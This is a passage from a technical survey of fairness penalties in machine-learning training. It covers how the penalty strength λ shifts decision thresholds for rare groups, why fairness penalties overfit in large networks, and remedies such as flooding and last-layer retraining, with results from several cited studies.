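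The language results are worse. Bakker and colleagues also trained a version that penalises race and gender together, leaving out ethnicity and language because those groups are so uneven. The Sinkhorn distances for the language groups were also much smaller in this version (42 for Spanish speakers, against about 28,900 after ordinary fine-tuning), but the parity gap by language was 20 points, against 7. Penalising language directly narrowed the parity gap from 7.4 to 5.3 points and the equalized odds gap from 17.4 to 9.3, but AUC for Spanish speakers fell from 62.8% to 50.9%, which is no better than guessing.

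One likely reason is that the penalty compares groups by how well each patient's scan matches that patient's own note, rather than by the model's predictions about glaucoma. Two groups can have identical distributions of that similarity while the model misses twice as many cases in one of them. The first section's criteria all concern predictions, and this penalty is not conditional on the diagnosis.

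Errors in the code may also have contributed. Bakker and colleagues found that the published program divides a group's similarity scores by their sum before measuring the distance. The average of 32 scores then always becomes 1/32, which removes any information about whether one group's scores are higher overall. The program also calculates similarity differently from the paper and selects the best model on the test data, which tends to inflate the results. But when Bakker and colleagues corrected the code, the penalty still did not consistently improve performance. The corrected version roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning for gender, the attribute they had tuned it on, but its AUC for race was more than 10 points lower.

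Rare groups may explain some of the language results. Spanish speakers are 1.7% of the patients, or about 120 of the 7,000 in the training set if the split is even. The program draws 32 patients from each group at every step, and training lasts ten passes with batches of 32, according to the supplement to *FairCLIP*. At that rate the penalty uses each Spanish speaker almost 600 times. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Bakker and colleagues also tried the method on predicting gender in FairFace, a collection of photographs balanced by race. The parity gap by race was 22.7 points without the penalty and 22.4 with it.

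## Setting the strength of the penalty

The effect of the measured distance between groups on training depends on the penalty strength λ, which is easy to misjudge when a cell is rare. A value as small as 0.005 can change many decisions in a small group but hardly any in a large one.

### What λ does to decisions

With unlimited data and no penalty, the rule that makes the fewest errors accepts everyone whose chance of being positive is at least 0.50. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017), an early version of their 2018 paper, proves that the best penalised rule still compares each person's chance with a threshold, but the threshold can differ from person to person.

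The formula is simplest when the model knows each person's group and the penalty is λ times the equal opportunity gap. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, derived the thresholds that close the gap completely. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give them for any λ:

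- group with the lower true positive rate: threshold = 1 / (2 + λ/q)
- group with the higher true positive rate: threshold = 1 / (2 − λ/q)

Here q is the size of that group's positive cell as a share of the whole population.

An example with counts shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 10,000 people include 100 positives in a small group B (q = 1%) and 1,000 positives in a large group A (q = 10%), B has the lower true positive rate, and λ is 0.005. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point then lowers the penalty by 0.00005, which is equivalent to half an error among 10,000 people. In B, one extra true positive narrows the gap by a point and also removes an error, so it is worth up to 1.5 false positives. B's threshold therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.40, where there are 1.5 negatives for every positive. In A, the model must reject ten positives to get the same half-error reduction in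 the penalty, so A's threshold rises only to about 0.51.

Most of the additional members of B accepted at the lower threshold are false positives. If 40 members of B have chances of being positive spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50, the model now accepts about 18 more positives and 22 more negatives. B's true positive rate rises by 18 points, and the total number of errors rises by only 4 in 10,000. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a false positive harms the person, which an equal opportunity penalty does not measure.

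For demographic parity, the thresholds are 0.5 ± λ/(2π), where π is the group's share of the population. If B is 10% of the population, the same λ of 0.005 moves its threshold only to 0.475, because B as a whole is ten times as large as its positive cell.

If the model does not receive the group as an input, each person's threshold depends on what their features suggest about their group. This follows from the decision rules in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. In the example, someone whose features give no information about their group keeps a threshold of 0.50. Someone who, if positive, would be equally likely to belong to either group gets a threshold of about 0.45. The penalty therefore also helps members of A who resemble B, but does little for members of B who resemble A. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold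 result to several attributes.

The effect of a large λ depends on the form of the penalty. With the absolute gap, the best thresholds stop moving once the gap is zero, so raising λ further changes nothing. With the signed gap, a large λ pushes B past A and opens a gap in the other direction. A penalty on the squared gap acts like an absolute penalty with strength 2λ × gap, so it weakens as the gap narrows. It is only a fifth as strong at a gap of 2 points as at 10, and it never quite closes the gap.

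The effect of λ also depends on the task loss. The thresholds above assume that training minimises the error rate. If it minimises cross-entropy instead, and the penalty compares average probabilities, the same reasoning gives B a threshold of 1/(2 + λ/(2q)), so a threshold of 0.40 requires λ = 0.01. Other combinations of task loss and penalty may not lead to the best decisions. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* proves that this depends on how the smooth task loss and the smooth penalty interact, so an engineer cannot check them separately.

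### The same λ on a different mix of groups

Because the formula divides λ by q, a λ that is mild on one dataset can be drastic on another. With λ at 0.005, B's threshold changes with the size of its positive cell as follows:

| B's positive cell, share of data | B's threshold | False positives per true positive among people at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 1.1 |
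| 1% | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 6 |

A λ tuned on balanced data can be much too strong when the cells are unequal in size. If all four cells are equally large, a λ of 0.125 is needed to lower B's threshold to 0.40. When B's positive cell is only 1% of the data, the same λ pushes the threshold towards 0.07, and with an absolute penalty the threshold stops moving only where the gap closes. With HSIC, the same λ becomes too weak instead, because HSIC's built-in multiplier shrinks as a group becomes rare.

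Missing people and wrong labels also change the effect of λ. Sharma and Deshpande derive a threshold formula for biased data. It implies that losing half of group B at random has almost the same effect as doubling λ, which lowers B's threshold from 0.40 to 0.33 in the example. If officials have instead wrongly recorded a quarter of B's positives as negatives, a model without a penalty accepts only members of B whose true chance of being positive is at least 0.67. A λ of 0.005 brings that threshold back to 0.50, which maximizes accuracy. An engineer who moves from these records to corrected ones should therefore lower λ, even though the people are the same.

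### Choosing λ in practice

The simplest method is to train a model at each value of λ in a grid and compare the models on validation data. Sharma and colleagues show that the grid need not go above the size of the larger positive cell for equal opportunity, or above the share of the larger group for parity. In the example, the search for equal opportunity can stop at 0.10. The grid should be finer at small values, because 40% of the possible movement in B's threshold happens between 0 and 0.01.

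The engineer can plot each model's error against its gap and discard any model that another beats on both. The remaining models form a frontier. Sharma and colleagues estimate the best frontier that any model could achieve, using only each person's group and probability of being positive. On simulated data, census records and images, their estimate showed less error for a given gap than every method they compared except one, which optimises a different lower bound. If the trained models fall far short of such an estimate, the problem lies in the training method or the features, and changing λ will not solve it. But the estimate depends on accurate probabilities. For the census data, these came from a logistic regression, so any errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

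An engineer with a target, such as a gap of at most 5 points, can use the smallest λ that meets it. In theory, the gap shrinks and the error grows steadily as λ rises, so the engineer can find this value by bisection, trying the middle of the range and then searching the upper or lower half depending on the result. Finding λ to within 0.001 between 0 and 0.10 this way takes seven training runs instead of about a hundred. But trained networks follow this pattern less reliably, and the variation between runs in the FairCLIP replication would be enough to make bisection choose the wrong half. A coarse grid with several runs at each value is safer. Sharma and colleagues' statistical guarantee also extends easily to a fixed grid, but they leave the proof for bisection open.

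λ can also change during training. The engineer sets a limit on the gap, and the program repeatedly updates

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (measured gap − limit))

If the limit on the gap between groups is 5 points, λ rises when the gap is 12 points and falls when it is 2. This treats λ as the multiplier for a constraint on the gap. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) uses a related method. It solves a sequence of ordinary classification problems with different weights on errors, then combines the results into one randomised classifier.

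The update is risky when a cell is rare. With only one blond man in a typical CelebA batch, sampling noise alone would keep the average measured gap above a 5-point limit, so λ would keep rising even if the true gap were zero. It is better to update λ from running averages, or from a larger held-out sample once per pass through the data.

### A separate strength for each group

With more than two groups, a single λ has very different effects on large and small ones. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, give each group its own strength. They predict which patients with chronic kidney disease will develop end-stage disease in the following year, using American primary care records of 67,901 people, of whom 4.1% did. White patients are the reference group, and the loss, summed over all patients, includes a penalty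 for each of three other groups:

λ_g × number of patients in group g × (true positive rate of white patients − true positive rate of group g)

Multiplying by the group's size cancels the effect of rarity. The group's threshold becomes 1/(2 + λ_g/p), where p is the group's base rate, so two groups with the same base rate and the same λ_g get the same adjustment, however small they are. The penalty is also easy to implement, because it amounts to giving each positive in group g a weight of 1 + λ_g/p. The three penalised groups have base rates of about 7%, so a λ_g of 0.07 makes each of their positives count twice, which is more than a positive among white patients counts.

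Nakamoto and colleagues choose the strengths by random search with five-fold cross-validation. They draw many sets of strengths, train on four fifths of the data, and score each set on the remaining fifth by a weighted average of lost accuracy and remaining unfairness. The score can combine the groups' gaps in three ways: weight them by group size, weight them equally, or count only the largest. These are the main results, in per cent for accuracy and true positive rate and in percentage points for the gaps:

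| Method | Accuracy | True positive rate | Black patients' gap | Asian patients' gap | Hispanic non-white patients' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95 | 38 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Penalty, gaps weighted by group size | 95 | 39 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty, gaps weighted equally, moderate emphasis on fairness | 95 | 32 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty, largest gap only, strong emphasis on fairness | 90 | 31 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
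| Reductions approach, limit of 10 points | 96 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reductions approach, limit of 1 point | 95 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The second row seems to improve results with no downside, except for Asian patients. They are only 2% of the sample, so a selection score that weights gaps by group size barely changes when a penalty strength helps them. The loss keeps small groups from being ignored, but choosing the strength with this score means they can be ignored again. Weighting the gaps equally cuts the Asian gap to 4 points, but more patients are missed overall.

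The gaps for Asian patients are also uncertain. About 100 of them developed end-stage disease, which leaves about 20 in each validation fold, so one patient changes the measured rate in a fold by 5 points. The results by group are not entirely consistent either. Without a penalty, Nakamoto and colleagues list a true positive rate of 38% for both Black and white patients, but also a gap of 6 points between them. Their score counts a gap only when a group does worse than white patients, so it does not register unfairness when a penalty overshoots and the group does better.

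In simulations, improving fairness reduced accuracy more when groups were small. With equal emphasis on accuracy and fairness, moderately sized groups led to an 8-point gain in fairness and a 3-point loss in accuracy. When all the groups were small, fairness rose by 7 points and accuracy fell by 7, and the results varied more between runs.

### Enforcing the limit exactly

An engineer who wants to guarantee a limit on the difference between groups' average scores can build it into the network. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, add a final layer that takes the raw scores for a batch and finds the closest set of scores that meets the limit. Gradients pass through the layer, so the rest of the network is trained with the adjustment in place. Troxell and colleagues report better results than with penalties or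 with corrections made after training.

The layer removes the need to choose λ during training, but it treats groups of different sizes differently. Suppose a batch has 90 members of A and 10 of B, their average scores differ by 20 points, and the limit on that difference is 5. If the layer minimizes the sum of squared changes to the scores, it shifts every score in B by 13.5 points and every score in A by only 1.5.

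The guarantee is also narrower than it may sound. It covers average scores, so the groups can still differ widely in yes-or-no decisions. It applies within each batch, and Troxell and colleagues prove that the gap over all batches can exceed the limit by as much as

d × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

where p is a group's overall share, d is the largest deviation from that share in any batch, and R is the largest average score of any group in any batch. If d is 5 points and R is 0.5, the possible excess is 10 points for two equal groups but 28 points when one group is 10% of the data. Keeping the same proportions in every batch removes the excess, which is feasible in training but often not in a live system.

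Troxell and colleagues use λ again for small batches in a live system. The program adjusts each batch's scores with a penalty, then raises λ if the batch's gap exceeded the limit and lowers it otherwise. Over a long enough stream, the average gap per batch falls to the limit or below. The system needs people's group labels when it makes predictions. A person's score also depends on who else is in the batch, which would be hard to defend to a rejected applicant.

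### How much data the choice of λ needs

All these methods rely on estimates from limited data. Sharma and colleagues calculate sample sizes sufficient to estimate the thresholds for a given λ. For demographic parity, the threshold formula divides by the group's share of the population, π, so a small error in a small share causes a large error in the threshold. One condition for 95% confidence is a total sample of more than 8.8/π², which is about 35 people if the group makes up half of the population and 3,500 if it makes up 5%.

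A second condition on sample size depends on λ and the desired precision. At a fixed λ, the required sample size grows with 1/π⁴, so the 5% group would need 10,000 times as much data. This overstates the difference, because the same λ also moves the smaller group's threshold ten times as far. If the engineer scales λ so that both thresholds move equally, the ratio is again 100. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and a normal approximation gives a ratio of about 19.

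Checking whether a model meets its target is harder still. If B's positive cell is 1% of the population, a validation set of 1,000 people contains about ten positives from B. Suppose A's true positive rate is known to be 80% and the target is a gap of at most 5 points. A model then passes only if it finds exactly eight of B's ten positives. A fair model, with a true rate of 80% in B, passes 30% of the time, while a model with a rate of 70% passes 23% of the time. The test hardly distinguishes them, and trying many values of λ makes it likely that an unfair model will pass by luck. Measuring B's rate to within 5 points requires about 250 positives from B, or about 25,000 labelled people.

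Chzhen and colleagues partly solve this problem by estimating a group's true positive rate from the model's own probabilities. They add up the probabilities of the people the model accepts and divide by the sum for the whole group. This needs no labels beyond those used to fit the model, so every unlabelled member of B helps. They prove that the method approaches the best fair classifier as both the labelled and unlabelled samples grow. If few members of B are labelled, however, the probabilities may be wrong, and adding unlabelled people cannot correct them.

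*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) examines how limited data distorts the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It analyses a single linear model that serves two groups, defines fairness as equal prediction error, and varies the weight on one group's error instead of a penalty strength. Its bound on the distance between the intended and achieved errors scales with the inverse square roots of the two group sizes, so it depends mostly on the smaller group. If the groups have 9,000 and 1,000 people, and constants are ignored, adding 1,000 people to the smaller group reduces the bound by about 22%, compared with about 1% for adding them to the larger group.

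Fallah and colleagues also find that estimation error can raise one group's prediction error while lowering the other's, even when the weighted total barely changes. An engineer may therefore choose a balance between the groups and get a different one. If the same features predict the outcome similarly in both groups, it is better to collect more data from the group with more weight and more varied features. If they predict it very differently, and the engineer doesn't already know how the features are distributed in each group, roughly equal samples are better.

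### Signs that λ is too weak or too strong

λ is probably too weak if the gap on the training data stays within the range that repeated runs produce at λ = 0. If the training gap closes but the validation gap does not, the model is overfitting, and a larger λ is unlikely to help.

When λ is too large, errors rise in every group, scores bunch together, or the gap changes sign. In the extreme case, the model gives nearly everyone the same prediction, which closes every gap.

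Collapse is a bigger danger when positives are rare, because constant predictions then have a low cross-entropy. A model that predicts the base rate for everyone has a cross-entropy of 0.69 if half the population is positive, but only 0.17 if 4% is. In the second case, once λ times the distance exceeds 0.17, the constant model has a lower total loss than any model with that distance, however accurate. Separate thresholds for each group would usually be better than constant predictions, but a network that cannot infer the group, or that trains on noisy batches, may not learn them.

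In the kidney study, the reductions approach with a limit of 1 point came close to this kind of collapse. It kept every gap to 4 points or less and was 95% accurate, but it found only 4% of the patients who went on to develop end-stage disease. Predicting that no patient would develop it would have been 95.9% accurate. The comparison is probably unfair to the method, which minimises unweighted errors and so works with a threshold near 0.50, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues' models flag anyone with a risk above 0.15. Even so, someone who chose λ using only accuracy and the gaps would have accepted that model. To catch the failure, an engineer has to check the true positive rate and the share of positive predictions in each group at every λ.

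## Fine-tuning on labelled data without overfitting the penalty

Checking these rates only on the training data can still badly mislead an engineer. A large network can fit every training example, so that every cell has perfect accuracy and every error gap is zero, and then misclassify half of the blond men in new photographs. Researchers use the term fairness overfitting when the gap is larger on new data than on the training data. This is a serious risk in adaptation because the penalty acts only on the training examples.

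### How a perfect fit switches the penalty off

Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the average scores of blond women and blond men. Training changes the parameters according to the penalty's gradient, which is

2 × gap × (gradient of the gap)

Once the network gives every blond person in the training data a score close to 1, the gap is close to zero, and so is this gradient. MinDiff's distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, behaves the same way. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a gradient that is already close to zero.

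A good fit to the training data is most likely to be misleading in a rare cell. A network can lower its loss by learning what blond hair looks like or by memorising incidental details that identify particular images. Learning the general rule is much easier for the 22,880 blond women in the training data, but the 1,387 blond men are few enough to memorise one by one, which lowers both the task loss and the penalty as well as a general rule would.

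This mechanism does not affect demographic parity penalties. A network that labels every CelebA training image correctly calls 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men blond, so the parity gap is still 22 points and the penalty still influences training. But a parity penalty can overfit in another way, because a flexible network can close the gap by changing its predictions for particular training images. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with parity penalties on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, had larger gaps on new data than on training data, especially when there were few examples. With some penalties, the difference between the two gaps was twice as large as with ordinary training.

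*Equal Improvability* (2022) is only an apparent counterexample. It reports no fairness overfitting in a five-layer network that was very large for its small credit dataset, but its criterion is based on whether rejected applicants in each group could reach acceptance with limited effort. This does not depend on the true labels, so a perfect fit does not automatically satisfy the criterion, and the penalty stays active.

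### MinDiff in narrow and wide networks

The classic demonstration, by Veldanda and colleagues in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, used MinDiff on the CelebA hair-colour task. They trained versions of an 18-layer image network that differed only in width, the number of channels in the first block. Networks wider than about 11 could fit the training data perfectly. The penalty compared the scores of blond men with those of blond women. These are the test results, averaged over ten runs, with the gap in false negative rates in percentage points and the error in per cent:

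| Width | Can fit training data perfectly | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 7 | No | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Only the narrowest of these networks improved much, but its gap when trained with the penalty is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Veldanda and colleagues also tracked the gap on the training data. It starts small, because a network with random weights is equally inaccurate for every group, and grows as the network learns. In a wide network it returns to zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, so the penalty has no effect for the rest of the run.

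This experiment is a few years old, and its CelebA networks started from random weights rather than a pretrained model, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a model adapted today. A narrow network is not a good solution either. It still had a gap of 37 points, and *How Does Overparametrization Affect Performance on Minority Groups?* cites experiments in which larger models did better on minority groups when training did not use group labels.

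### Stopping the network from fitting perfectly

If a perfect fit disables the penalty, the obvious remedy is to prevent one. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data stops improving. Weight decay adds a cost for large parameters, which makes extreme scores and intricate fits expensive. Flooding replaces the task loss L with

|L − b| + b

where b is a chosen flood level. While the loss is above b, this changes nothing. Below b, the direction reverses and training pushes the loss back up. At a flood level of 0.1, the network typically gives the right label a probability of about 90%, which leaves the scores uncertain enough for the penalty to move them.

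Veldanda and colleagues compared these remedies by the error that remained once the gap was acceptable. After training each network, they chose separate thresholds for men and women that held the gap to at most 10 points, and then measured the test error. The comparison therefore applies to systems that may use a person's sex when they make decisions. These are the errors in per cent:

| Training on CelebA | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
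|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.9 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| MinDiff alone | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.001 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| MinDiff, weight decay of 0.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| MinDiff, flood level of 0.05 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| MinDiff, flood level of 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

In the widest network, flooding and early stopping each cut the error from 6.1% to 4.7%. But the best remedy depends on the data. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding barely helped. Smaller batches, which also slow the fit, helped only in networks close to the minimum width needed for a perfect fit.

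The table has no row for a regularised network without MinDiff, so some of the improvement may not be due to the penalty. Indirect evidence suggests that the penalty contributes. With early stopping, the widest network's error fell from 5.5% to 4.7% as λ rose from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas without early stopping it rose slightly.

Early stopping should monitor only the task loss. When Veldanda and colleagues monitored the total loss, which includes the penalty, the widest network's error was 6.8% rather than 4.7%, possibly because the gap between groups grows from almost nothing as the network begins to learn. The total loss can therefore start rising and trigger early stopping while the network is still improving at its task.

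Flooding controls only the average loss over all images, so the network can still memorise a rare cell. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images. Even if the network gave each of them only a 14% probability of being blond, a loss of about 2, they would add just 0.017 to the average. The network can therefore memorise every blond man while keeping its average loss at 0.1, as long as it stays unsure about enough other people. A separate flood level for each cell would prevent this.

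### Penalising held-out data instead

A different idea is to let the network fit the training data and compute the penalty on examples that the task loss does not use. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested this on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ordinary photographs to detect five conditions. These are the average differences between men's and women's AUC, in percentage points:

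| Method | Training data | Validation data (about 44,700 images) | Test data (234 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Equalized odds penalty on training data | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Parity penalty on training data | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Equal-loss penalty on training data | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Equalized odds penalty on validation data | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Parity penalty on validation data | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
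| Equal-loss penalty on validation data | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 |

All three penalties, when computed on held-out data, led to a larger test gap than using no penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted the penalty on the held-out data too. They add that these penalties are poor proxies for a difference in AUC, since they slightly widened that difference even on the data used to compute them.

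The evidence that penalties made the model less fair is weak because the test set is small. If 25 of about 105 women have a condition and the AUC is 80%, the standard error of that AUC is about 6 points. No penalty changed the average test gap by that much. On the far larger validation set, the gap was already below 1 point without a penalty, and no penalty on the training data changed it by more than half a point. The experiment does show that the penalties had almost nothing to correct in training, where the gap was 0.2 points from the start.

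The equal-loss penalty, which compares the groups' average task losses, was less successful than it appears. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it cut the test gap in AUC between men and women from 8.8 to 1.6 points, but mainly by lowering men's AUC from 89.6% to 83.5%. Women's AUC rose by only about a point, and the differences between age groups grew. A network flexible enough to close a gap by sex can do so at the expense of groups that the penalty does not compare.

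In face recognition, holding out photographs rather than people for validation can lead researchers to choose a model that works worse on new people. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a recogniser with a stricter requirement for women, so that photographs of the same woman had to be further from everyone else's. This requirement has the same aim as a balance penalty but is a different method. On new photographs of people from the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

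### How the smallest cell limits what carries over

The number of examples in the smallest cell limits how well equalized odds carries over to new data. Laakom and colleagues prove bounds on the average difference between the gap on new data and the gap in training. Their basic bound for equalized odds on n training examples is approximately

√(2 × n × I) / (size of the smallest cell + 2)

where I is the mutual information between the trained parameters and the training data, a measure of how much the parameters reveal about the examples. A model that memorises has a large I. The corresponding bound for demographic parity depends on the sizes of whole groups.

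On CelebA, with I held constant, the equalized odds bound is 29 times larger than it would be with four equal cells, because there are so few blond men. The parity bound is only 3% larger than it would be with equal numbers of men and women. Under the same formula, discarding more than 96% of the images to leave a balanced subset of 1,569 per cell makes the equalized odds bound almost six times smaller.

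This basic bound is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter, because its guarantee is useless for a real network. To guarantee a difference of less than 10 points on the full CelebA data, the value of I would have to be below 0.06, which would mean that the network had learned almost nothing. Laakom and colleagues therefore derive tighter bounds from the model's losses instead of its parameters, and these track the observed differences on COMPAS well.

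Based on the same analysis, Laakom and colleagues filled half of every batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples from COMPAS and gender as the attribute, this cut the parity gap on new data from 2.6 to 0.3 points for a difference-in-means penalty and from 9.8 to 0.8 for HSIC. For the Prejudice Remover, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 12.6 points. Less overfitting may not fully explain the improvements, because balanced batches also make the HSIC penalty stronger at the same λ. About four fifths of the people in COMPAS are men, and HSIC's built-in multiplier is nearly 2.5 times larger for an even split than for that one.

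### Aiming past equality

If closing the gap between groups on the training data leaves a gap on new data, the engineer can aim for a training gap in the opposite direction. *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* (ICML 2026) shows that this overcompensation can work where ordinary fairness constraints fail in overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. For example, if a model gives blond men and women equal average scores in training but favours women on new photographs, the constraint could require a slightly higher average for men in training.

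It is hard to know how much to overcompensate. The paper approaches this through representer coefficients. In the models it analyses, a prediction is a weighted sum of the new example's similarities to the training examples, and the coefficients are the weights. A network that memorises its rare examples may give them unusually large or small weights. The analysis finds that equalized odds holds in a strong form when the average coefficients of the groups are balanced, so that each group contributes equally to the predictions on average. The paper also gives a range in which to search for the right amount of overcompensation, and the engineer can estimate this range from the data.

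The theory describes the limit of very large models and datasets, though the results closely match the behaviour of moderately large models. When a cell is rare, the estimate of how far to overcompensate will be uncertain, and overcompensating too much creates a gap in the opposite direction. The method therefore needs a held-out check on the rare cell as much as an ordinary penalty does.

### Updating only the last layer

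For most adaptation tasks, it is simpler to make the trainable part of the network too small to memorise the data, as in the last-layer method of Mao and colleagues described at the start. This can work only if the frozen layers already contain the information needed to classify the rare cell correctly, which Mao and colleagues tested. A network trained on the original CelebA images classified only 26.8% of its worst cell correctly. They then cut the hair out of the photographs, put it on a plain grey background, and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images, 107 per cell. The worst cell's accuracy on the other hair-only images was 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for a network that had learned its features from balanced data. The unbalanced data had taught the network to recognise blond hair, but its original last layer combined the features badly.

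The main experiment separates the effect of balanced data from the effect of the penalty. "Balancing" here means an equal number of images in every cell, 1,569 in each. Mao and colleagues used features from two networks, one trained on CelebA itself and one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The equalized odds gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over twenty runs:

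| What changed | CelebA features: training gap | Test gap | ImageNet features: training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Last layer only | 30.8 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 41.2 |
| Last layer, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 30.2 |
| Last layer, with balancing | 10.0 | 20.7 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| Last layer, with both | 3.1 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

Applying the penalty to the whole network gave a perfect result in training but a gap of 50 points on new images. Using both balancing and the penalty on the last layer gave the smallest gap with either set of features. Compared with tuning the last layer alone, this lowered weighted accuracy from 91.3% to 89.2% with CelebA features and from 87.1% to 84.1% with ImageNet features. A related experiment suggests that this approach helps the rare cell. When Mao and colleagues minimised the loss of the worst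 cell instead of a gap, that cell's accuracy was 80.3% with last-layer tuning on balanced data, compared with 39.3% when they trained the whole network.

Last-layer tuning also solves the problem of small batches. The frozen layers give the same features for an image every time, so the features need to be computed only once, and the last layer can then be trained on all the images at every step, as Mao and colleagues did. With 1,569 images in each cell and a standard deviation of 0.2, sampling noise produces an apparent gap of only about 0.7 points, compared with 20 points in a typical random batch of 128.

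The comparison with training the whole network is less controlled than it looks, because full training used unbalanced data and continued to a perfect fit, without effective early stopping. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives insufficient tuning as one reason why comparisons between methods of this kind are unreliable, and this may be an example.

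Results for other parts of the network suggest that balancing accounts for much of the improvement. Mao and colleagues divided the network into an input layer, four blocks and a last layer, and updated one part at a time on balanced data with the penalty:

| Part updated | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|
| Input layer | 18.2 |
| Block 1 | 7.1 |
| Block 2 | 8.1 |
| Block 3 | 8.4 |
| Block 4 | 13.5 |
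| Last layer | 10.9 |

The last layer is not the best choice here. Block 4 contains about three quarters of this network's parameters, yet updating it on only 6,276 images gave a far smaller gap than the 49.9 points from updating the whole network on unbalanced data. Updating an early block is worth trying when the last layer does not close the gap, although it takes more computing because the features change at every step.

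A small last layer can also overfit if it receives too many features. On Waterbirds, Veldanda and colleagues froze a pretrained network, expanded its features at random and trained only a final linear classifier. Once it had about 400 features, the classifier fitted the 4,795 training images perfectly, and MinDiff had no effect from that point on. Mao and colleagues had a similar ratio of images to features on CelebA, but their training accuracy stayed around 90%. An engineer therefore can't predict from the parameter count alone whether the penalty will stay active, and has to check the training loss.

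It also matters whether the frozen layers were trained on the examples used for fine-tuning. Of the 1,569 blond men in the balanced set, 1,387 were in the data used to train the CelebA features. When Mao and colleagues used both balancing and the penalty, the test gap exceeded the training gap by 7.6 points with these features and by 4.1 points with ImageNet features, which came from a network trained on none of these images. A plausible explanation is that the CelebA network had partly memorised the blond men, which made its features look more reliable than they were.

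The balanced set also contains every blond man outside the test data, so none were left for choosing λ independently. The test set has only 180 blond men, which puts the standard error of their true positive rate at about 3 percentage points. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, but the exact sizes of the smallest gaps between them are unreliable.

Weighting the examples is an alternative to discarding images. According to *Thumb on the Scale*, weighting fails in networks that can separate the training data perfectly, but it still works for retraining the last layer if the weights account for the layer's size relative to the data.

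### A wrong denominator in the penalty

The equalized odds formula that Mao and colleagues print, with its division by group size instead of cell size, also appears in the work of Cherepanova and colleagues, who credit it to an earlier paper. It distorts the gap far more on unbalanced CelebA data than in the invented population. Blond people are 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men, so the false negative term is

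|0.242 × miss rate of blond women − 0.020 × miss rate of blond men|

The penalty is zero when the model misses blond men about 12 times as often as blond women. Suppose it misses 40% of blond men and 10% of blond women. The two parts are then 0.8% and 2.4%, so the formula treats the women as the worse-served group. The penalty would fall if the model missed more blond men.

These figures follow from the printed formula, and the code used in the experiments may have calculated something different. The results are consistent with the formula, however. On CelebA, the penalty alone still halved the gap on unbalanced data, possibly because a last layer that finds more blond women will usually find more blond men too. On UTKFace, a face dataset with age as the label and sex as the attribute, the penalty alone reduced the gap only from 15.2 to 14.0 points on unbalanced data, compared with 10.4 to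 2.6 on balanced data. A wrong denominator would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes.

When all cells are the same size, the formula gives exactly half of the true gap, which has the same effect as halving λ. When cell sizes differ, the engineer should divide by the size of each cell. Anyone who reuses published code for this penalty should check which denominator it uses.

### Low-rank adapters

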